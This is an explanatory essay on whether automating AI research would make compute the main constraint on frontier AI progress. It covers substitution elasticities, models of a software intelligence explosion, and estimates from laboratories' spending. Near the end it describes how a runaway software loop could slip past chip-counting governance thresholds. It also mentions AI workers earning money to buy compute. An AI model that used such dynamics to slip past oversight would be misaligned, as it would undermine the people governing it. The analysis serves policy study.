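# How automating AI research would change which input limits frontier AI progress

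## The argument, and what it means for an input to bind

Frontier AI progress is the improvement of the most capable AI systems, which a small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build at great expense. It depends on compute, research labour and data. Compute means AI chips and the electricity to run them, though a country can have plenty of one and little of the other. Companies use some of their compute for a model's final training run (training compute) and some to test research ideas before committing to that run (experiment compute). For example, they might try a different mix of training text or a change in the network's design on a smaller model first. Research labour is the thinking, coding and judging that goes into this work, whether people or AI systems do it. Labour and experiments produce better algorithms, data and training methods, which yield more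 capability from the same chips. These gains are called software progress. Models also need data to learn from, such as text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and practice problems with checkable answers.

These inputs have all grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, has risen about threefold a year, though one estimate is as high as tenfold. The paper also cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI put into developing models in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Because the inputs all grew at once,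 it is hard to tell from the historical record which one was holding the others back.

Opinion used to lean towards people as the limiting input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a survey of AI researchers that compute is not an all-purpose way to influence progress and that talent is in some ways more important. Since then, AI systems have taken over much of researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

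One argument is that if this trend continues until AI systems do all of the researchers' work, talent and ideas will stop being scarce, computing power will almost alone determine who leads, and whoever controls chips and electricity will control the frontier. Some policy advice already comes close to this view. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes compute as the principal measure of competition between the United States and China, and puts the American stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 at about three times the Chinese one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues the opposite, that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers can also improve algorithms and model designs, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are working around their shortage of hardware.

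### When an input binds

The binding input is the one where a small increase would speed progress most, because the others are plentiful relative to it. A lab with a hundred promising ideas and enough chips to test ten of them is short of compute. If it gets ten times the chips but no new ideas, it will soon be short of researchers. An input can therefore be essential without binding, like electricity at a company that has spare power but no chips left to plug in.

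Economists measure an input's effect on output with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The binding input is the one with the largest elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a budget gives information about these elasticities. A company that minimizes the cost of producing its output spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity, so a laboratory that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute is behaving as if 1% more compute would raise its research effort by about two thirds of a percent.

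An input can bind without deciding who leads. Long training runs currently take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If every laboratory waits the same three months, the wait slows the frontier but gives no laboratory an advantage. An input decides the lead only if laboratories hold unequal amounts of it and those with less cannot easily work around the shortage.

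### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, including the choice of which ideas to pursue.
2. A company can copy AI labour at will, and each copy costs only the compute that runs it.
3. Research also requires experiments, and experiments require compute.
4. Anyone with enough compute can rediscover or copy the ideas of others.
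5. No other input, such as data, runs short before compute does.
6. Therefore chips and electricity decide who leads.

With full automation and cheap copying, a company can add researchers by using more compute. Because research requires experiments, cleverer researchers can't fully make up for a lack of chips. If rivals can copy ideas, no laboratory keeps a private advantage for long, and if nothing else runs short, laboratories are left to compete only over compute. Someone who doubts one or two of these five claims may still think that compute is becoming more important, but the conclusion as stated needs all five.

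### How far labour can stand in for compute

Suppose for the moment that research takes just two inputs, experiment compute K and labour L. A standard formula for combining two inputs, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research, is

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here R is the combined research input from compute and labour, α sets the weight of compute relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with few chips can compensate with more labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon helps little unless the other also increases.

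With α = 0.5 and one unit of each input, R = 1. If labour increases tenfold while compute stays fixed, and ρ = −0.2, labour's term becomes 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and 0.815 to the power −5 is about 2.8. Ten times the researchers therefore produce about 2.8 times the research input. Other values of σ give quite different answers.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | ρ | Research input after tenfold labour | Gain from a further 1% of compute |
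|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.50% |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 0.61% |
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1.0 | 1.00% |

Before the extra labour arrived, another 1% of compute was worth 0.50% in every row, so the last column tests the common claim that plentiful AI labour makes compute the bottleneck. The claim holds when σ is below 1, and in that case there is also a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift while compute stays fixed. When σ is 1, compute matters as much as before. When σ is above 1, compute matters less because the laboratory can do nearly everything with labour. It is unsettled which row describes AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports estimates of σ near 0 from one version of its model and well above 1 from another.

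### When compute buys the researchers

The worked example lets labour grow without taking compute from experiments, but AI researchers run on chips, and in the short run those chips could be running experiments instead. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that, while human researchers are still at work, a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best people, and should keep the compute for experiments. Laboratories evidently do see a return on using compute for AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026, in a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

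Let C be a laboratory's R&D compute, the total it spends on experiments and on running AI researchers, and let s be the share that runs AI researchers. Write q for the amount of research work that one unit of that compute yields. Under full automation, labour is L = q × sC and experiment compute is K = (1 − s)C. Put both into the formula, and C comes out as a common factor:

R = C × [α(1 − s)^ρ + (1 − α)(qs)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

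The expression in brackets does not depend on C. The best split s depends on q, α and σ, but a laboratory with twice the chips would choose the same split and get exactly twice the research input, R. This holds for any σ. Even if labour and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all, doubling compute doubles R, because the laboratory can double both.

The supply of people no longer limits L, although human researchers still add something to it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per day, and that an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way and assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's do. Even 2 million would far exceed the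 few thousand researchers a frontier company employs.

Automation of this sort also widens the gap between rich and poor laboratories. If two laboratories have equally good staffs but one has ten times the experiment compute, then at σ = 1 and α = 0.5 it has 3.2 times the research input, because the equal staffs narrow the gap. If AI researchers of equal quality replace both staffs, the ratio becomes 10. The research group Epoch AI expects an effect in this direction, suggesting in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that companies able to run more AI researchers could pull further ahead in capability even if the ratio of their compute to their rivals' stayed fixed.

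### Why "more" falls short of "nearly all"

So compute matters more once AI does the research, and the reason does not depend on the disputed value of σ. But the equation still contains q, the quality of the models and algorithms a developer already has, alongside C, so it does not follow that compute is nearly all that matters.

Here σ comes back in. Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers become ten times as productive per unit of compute, and it then divides its chips between them and experiments in the best way. Starting from q = 1 and α = 0.5, research input rises tenfold with perfect substitutes, 3.2 times at σ = 1 and only 1.8 times when σ is near 0. In that last case all the laboratory can do with better AI researchers is run fewer of them and hand the freed chips to experiments, which at most doubles its output. Now give a rival four times as many chips. At σ = 1 the smaller laboratory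 can still draw level, if its AI researchers are 16 times as productive as the rival's. With σ near 0 it cannot draw level at all. Before automation, then, σ settled whether compute was the bottleneck, and after automation it settles how far better models can make up for fewer chips. (The sum leaves out one thing in the smaller laboratory's favour, that better algorithms may make the experiments cheaper too.)

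We can estimate real differences in q with Cunningham and colleagues' formula for AI labour, which multiplies the compute that runs it by the AI model's capability raised to a power γ. If capability is the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. A laboratory whose best model is five points ahead would then get as much AI labour as a rival that devotes two to four and a half times as many chips to running AI researchers. This range is only a rough guide, because the estimates are out of date and come from combining two studies. It is still of the same order of magnitude as the gaps in compute that governments are fighting over.

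Even this may understate the value of a better model, because it assumes that enough quantity can always make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from which tasks it can do at all, and more compute improves only the efficiency.

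*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI progress without human labour. A laboratory's pace of progress equals the research productivity of its current AI model times its research compute raised to a power, which the calibration sets at one half, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Research productivity rises tenfold between the point where AI automates machine learning engineering and the point where it outdoes human experts in every field. On those figures, a laboratory at the earlier point would need 100 times the compute of a laboratory at the later one to advance as fast. The leader's head start therefore outweighs any plausible advantage in chips.

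A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that q comes from earlier research, which itself required compute, so a lead in q is only stored-up compute. The supply of chips also grows so fast that a latecomer can soon retrace the leader's path. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses a similar model and lets compute grow fourfold a year, finds that a laboratory starting a year late needs an eighth of its compute to do this, instead of half. But retracing that path does not by itself mean overtaking the leader, and controlling new chips does not remove the leader's advantage from past research if that research stays private. Anthropic, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, describes its "compute multipliers" as an advantage that rivals will find hard to replicate, and expects its model Claude to discover more of them by itself. Anthropic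 has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, automation would widen the gaps in q between laboratories, and the leader at the moment of automation could stay ahead of a rival with more chips. The step from "more" to "nearly all" therefore depends mostly on premise 4, that ideas do not stay private.

### What would test each premise

Full automation (premise 1) has not arrived. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share a of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research can exceed what the human staff would manage alone by at most a factor of (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ here measures how easily one task replaces another. At his value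 of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows about a sixfold gain, and automating nine tenths allows about a 370-fold gain. People remain the bottleneck as long as there are tasks only they can do, but the limit they impose can be high well before full automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about how far automation will go, and even about whether new data would settle the question. Two more direct tests are trials in which AI systems have to invent a training method, and the bargaining power of researchers. If companies still make concessions to keep a few employees, something in those employees' work is still scarce.

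The relevant case for premise 2, the copying of AI labour, is Anthropic in 2026. An outside assessment tried to separate the research speed-up due to AI labour from the part due to more compute. If extra chips alone could explain a speed-up, it would be weak evidence that copies of an AI system do a researcher's job.

σ matters to the argument through premise 3, the need for experiments. Two cases bear on it, a model of a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates from four laboratories' spending. If substitutability were high, research input would still depend on compute, but a laboratory with fewer chips could make up for much more of the shortfall with better models.

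Chinese laboratories, which work with far fewer chips than their American rivals, are a test of premise 4, that ideas spread. If ideas spread easily, every laboratory ends up with a similar q, and chips decide the order among them. But if copying also takes much less compute than inventing, laboratories with few chips can stay close behind. The argument therefore holds only if ideas are easy to copy for laboratories with many chips but hard to copy for those with few. Epoch AI gives examples of fast copying, including a small academic team that came near to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI guesses that distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold without closing it.

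Among the other possible shortages (premise 5), data is the most likely to limit progress instead of compute. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so faster research would ease the shortage. This reply is stronger for coding and mathematics, where a model can check its own attempts, than for biology, where it may have to wait for a laboratory result. Electricity is a separate question because the conclusion groups it with chips. Comparing two very large data centres, Horinger in China and Colossus 2 in the United States, shows which of the two runs short first.

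The US chip rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in data centres abroad, tests this conclusion. If compute almost alone determines who leads, a government that can withhold it should be able to hold a rival back, and for longer as AI takes over more of the research.

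## A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips

In 2025, Tom Davidson analysed for the research organisation Forethought the case of a laboratory that can get no more chips but can have as many AI researchers as it likes. If the laboratory's progress soon levels off, whoever controls the supply of chips can hold it back. But its AI might keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate on the chips it already has. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, and it would make control over new chips matter much less.

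### How fast progress could go on fixed chips

Davidson takes the constant-elasticity formula for combining experiment compute K with labour L, and treats the result as the speed of software progress relative to today's. He fixes K at 1, gives the two inputs equal weight and lets L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so in the end only the compute term is left:

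maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

With ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, or 32, so the laboratory can't improve its software more than about 30 times as fast as it does today, no matter how many AI researchers it adds or how clever they are. This cap falls to 4 at ρ = −0.5 and to 2 at ρ = −1. The formula also gives the speeds below the cap.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labour | Cap |
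|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Davidson considers values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 roughly equivalent until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. This slightly overstates their similarity, because the speeds already differ by a factor of three by then. He also leaves out the chips needed to run the AI researchers, so a real laboratory would do somewhat worse.

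The cap limits the laboratory's speed. At 32 times today's pace, a laboratory would make a decade of software progress in about four months if new ideas stayed as easy to find as they are now. Sceptics argue that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last and a laboratory at its cap starts to slow down.

The case for a low cap comes mostly from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that economists commonly find inputs to be complements, and cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap below 6, and Epoch AI expects a software explosion with this elasticity to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. Epoch AI also reports that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both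 the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments drive much of the progress. It concedes that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and the attempt to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gave contradictory answers.

### More experiments from the same chips

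Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and has doubts about one below 30, because unlimited researchers could learn much more from the experiments a laboratory has the chips to run. They could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing ideas at a smaller scale, so estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck in AI.

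He also doubts that those estimates are very informative about an intelligence explosion. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They are also based on the number of workers, regardless of ability. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey that Davidson cites was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

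The history of AI is also evidence against a very low ρ. Compute in large training runs has grown roughly a billionfold since 2010, far more than the number of researchers. The formula is symmetrical, so if ρ were −0.4, adding chips without adding people would have stopped helping much long ago, but laboratories still want more chips.

Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments that research depends on. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Research input doubles, as it would if the laboratory had doubled its chips, so the cap rises as the software improves.

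A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. If each of these takes 1% of the laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only a hundred at a time, however good its algorithms become. This version of the objection also fits the history better, because the number of such experiments has not grown with the supply of chips. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

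That is good evidence that near-frontier experiments are not the only thing that matters. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory whose chips never increase, because during those ten years researchers kept getting larger machines to work with. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pre-training (the long first phase of training, mostly on text) have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements, in other words, pay off only in bigger training runs. In an extreme version of this, a model's capability is

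C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this would hold in an explosion. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have large machines, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that suit it.

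Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, so an explosion would compress at least five years of growth at that rate into less than one. A laboratory that achieved three years' growth in one would fall short of this threshold but still pull well ahead of any rival moving at today's pace.

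### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies who had experience running such experiments. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee worked at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would have extra compute of their own.

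Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three.

They disagreed most about how far small experiments can replace large ones. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, and another expected a tenfold speedup. Some methods can't be tested this way because they work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

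These answers fit Davidson's range for ρ surprisingly well. Davidson and Houlden put the average of the overall estimates at a fivefold speed-up, which they convert into a tenfold speed-up of software progress alone by assuming that software accounts for half of AI progress. With equal weights, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour when ρ is −0.2. The interviewees also estimated the gain from each source, such as fewer bugs and better priorities, and these gains combine to a 28-fold speed-up, which corresponds to a ρ just below 0.

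Five people are a small sample, though, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Compute also kept growing in the scenario, so over several years a laboratory with fixed chips would do worse than the five estimated.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even if progress speeds up a lot when AI takes over the research, it might then either accelerate further, into an explosion, or gradually die down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the difference with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. But each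 doubling takes more papers than the last, because the easy discoveries come first.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Each doubling comes sooner than the last if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the workforce then grows faster than the difficulty. This happens, for example, if the number rises by half. If it more than doubles, such as by tripling, difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows.

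Eth and Davidson express this with a quantity r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Even when progress is slowing down, it can be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

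Researchers can estimate r today by comparing the growth of a field's software efficiency with the growth of its research effort. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that this method treats researchers' thinking as the only cause of progress, although experiments probably contribute a great deal. Eth and Davidson agree that a fixed number of chips could lower r considerably, and they reduce their own best guess from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

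Davidson and Houlden later went through the corrections one at a time.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pre-training, for example through fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, which made new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
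| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Their simulations hold compute fixed and begin with software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of overall AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress happen in one year.

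The outcome depends on the two upward corrections, which together multiply r by nearly three. Without them, the next two steps alone would lower r to about 0.6. The first correction has some support from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, but the second is largely a judgement. The simulations also assume that σ is 1, so they contain no cap of the kind in Davidson's other analysis. An explosion requires both an r above 1 and a bottleneck weak enough to let the acceleration continue.

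Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reach a lower figure from data on laboratories. They give compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. If the number of chips is fixed, only the labour part grows as software improves, so the effective returns are divided by three and fall below 1. They also stress that the data are poor. For instance, counts of a laboratory's own staff and chips leave out ideas from universities. The same cut would reduce the figure of 4 in the table above to 1.3, still above 1, so the dispute is at least as much about the upward corrections as about compute.

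Cunningham and colleagues start from the AI systems laboratories already have. In their model, the loop sustains itself without more chips or staff when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the effect of better algorithms on capability, and the effect of capability on research effort. They put the first at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product then exceeds 1 if a one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

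Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's best model gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. But they also believe each point is worth more than it used to be, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

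Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provide more direct evidence that AI labour alone runs into diminishing returns. In these tests, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did on the same task.

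### Limits that more chips would not lift

Even with plenty of chips, ten researchers working at the same time get less done than one researcher would in ten times as long, because they duplicate one another's work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. Davidson and Houlden represent this with a parallelisation penalty, an exponent λ of 0.6. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, while having the original number think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 5.5.

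Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress, as a constant penalty implies. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. He argues that a project can absorb only a limited amount of research effort at any time, and that raising this limit requires its own technology, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

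The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers, the usual predictions of an explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing growth to keep accelerating.

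AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because each copy can start with the same knowledge and read the others' results directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

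Experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Training a new model takes the longest. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

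Data could be a more lasting limit. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need measurements from the physical world, which arrive far more slowly than AI researchers can think. Another believed most AI workers would be best used to write training data. Large teams of models would solve problems together, and the next model would learn to match the whole team's output.

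Cunningham and colleagues also cite the view that most past algorithmic progress consisted of better data. If so, that would weaken Forethought's reply that faster research eases a shortage. Filtering internet text more carefully looks like a one-time gain, but AI may be able to produce many practice problems for later stages of training.

Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results a computer can check than in all tasks. Those tasks may be enough to keep AI research accelerating, since much of it is programming. But in fields such as drug development or robotics, a rival with better test facilities might keep up despite having far fewer chips.

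### What a software loop would do to the power of chips

If compute bottlenecks are strong, chips determine who leads. A laboratory with four times the experiment compute has a cap four times as high, and a smaller rival cannot exceed its own cap, however many AI researchers it has. But strong bottlenecks also slow progress for everyone. At ρ = −0.5, a laboratory on fixed chips never gets beyond four times today's speed. A country cut off from advanced chips would then be further behind, but it would also have more time to build its own before the leader's AI became overwhelmingly better.

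With weak bottlenecks and an r above 1, starting earlier can matter more than having more chips. In the toy model's accelerating case, the number of papers needed rises by half with each doubling. The leader's doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, for a total of eight months, after which the arithmetic gives unlimited progress. A rival with four times the chips starts with four AI researchers and covers the same ground in two months. If it starts more than six months after the leader, it never catches up. With a parallelisation penalty of 0.6, four times the chips make research only 2.3 times as fast, so if the leader still needs eight months, a head start of about four and a half months is enough to stay ahead.

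In the fizzling case, the rival's larger stock of chips always lets it overtake the leader. Even if the leader has a year's head start, the rival catches up 16 months after the leader began. A software explosion can therefore turn a temporary lead in models into one that a rival with more chips can't overcome. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies could grow into a large gap in power.

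Real software can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation, but they admit that this is the most uncertain number in their model. Once the leader reaches the limit, the rival can catch up, and when their software is equally good, the one with more chips is stronger again. The leader keeps its advantage only if it gets more chips before the rival catches up. Some of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected AI companies to do this by having some of their AI workers earn money for compute, and one suggested that they might buy chip companies outright.

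A software loop would also weaken rules that depend on counting chips. Eth and Davidson note that many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware or on requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If software became 100,000 times as efficient, a training run of 10^21 operations could match one that used to need 10^26, and it would fall below any threshold set between the two. They recommend that outsiders also monitor companies' research progress and test the models that companies use internally.

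The leader would also have to keep its software secret. Suppose that in the toy model's explosion, a rival with four times as many chips steals the leader's latest AI model in the seventh month, when the leader is a month from finishing. The rival can then finish in about a week.

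## What four laboratories' spending says about swapping compute for researchers

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, limits how far a laboratory short of chips can compensate with better AI researchers. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research in 2025, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Before then, the debate that Forethought joined relied on a figure from American manufacturing.

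### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Compute has become much cheaper relative to salaries. A laboratory that can easily do with chips what it used to do with people will respond by buying far more compute per researcher. One that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. If laboratories minimise their costs, the constant-elasticity formula implies that

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

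where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of compute. When w/r doubles, compute per employee rises fourfold if σ is 2, by 41% if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0. So σ is the slope of a line through the data. At exactly 1 the laboratory keeps dividing its budget the same way, and above 1 it spends a growing share on compute as compute gets cheaper.

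None of the four companies publishes these quantities in full, so Whitfill and Wu estimated them from several sources. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a database of private companies, which does not separate researchers from other staff. For wages, they used DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using that year.

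Research compute was the hardest figure to find. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's known models for each year and assumed that research used a third as much. They took that ratio from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending and applied it to every company and every year.

### Two answers from the same data

The baseline version uses unadjusted research compute. The other version divides research compute by the training compute of the company's current models to count near-frontier experiments, on the reasoning that bigger models need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and gave each company its own constant. They then repeated the estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

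| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Wages predicted from local wage levels | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

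In the baseline, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, but in the other version they are close to perfect complements. The second estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the lowest value σ can take. When Whitfill and Wu allow for their doubts about the data, the standard errors on the two main estimates grow to 0.66 and 0.42. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from 1, the baseline above it and the other below.

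Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which overstates how well the baseline estimate holds up. Calculating compute prices differently lowers that estimate to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

How productive a laboratory's AI researchers must be to make up for having fewer chips depends heavily on which figure for σ is right. In the earlier example, a laboratory has a quarter of its rival's chips, AI does all the research, and the two inputs have equal weight. If σ is 2.58, the laboratory matches its rival once its AI researchers are six times as productive as the rival's. If σ is 0.89, they must be about 20 times as productive. If σ is near 0, the laboratory can never catch up, as before.

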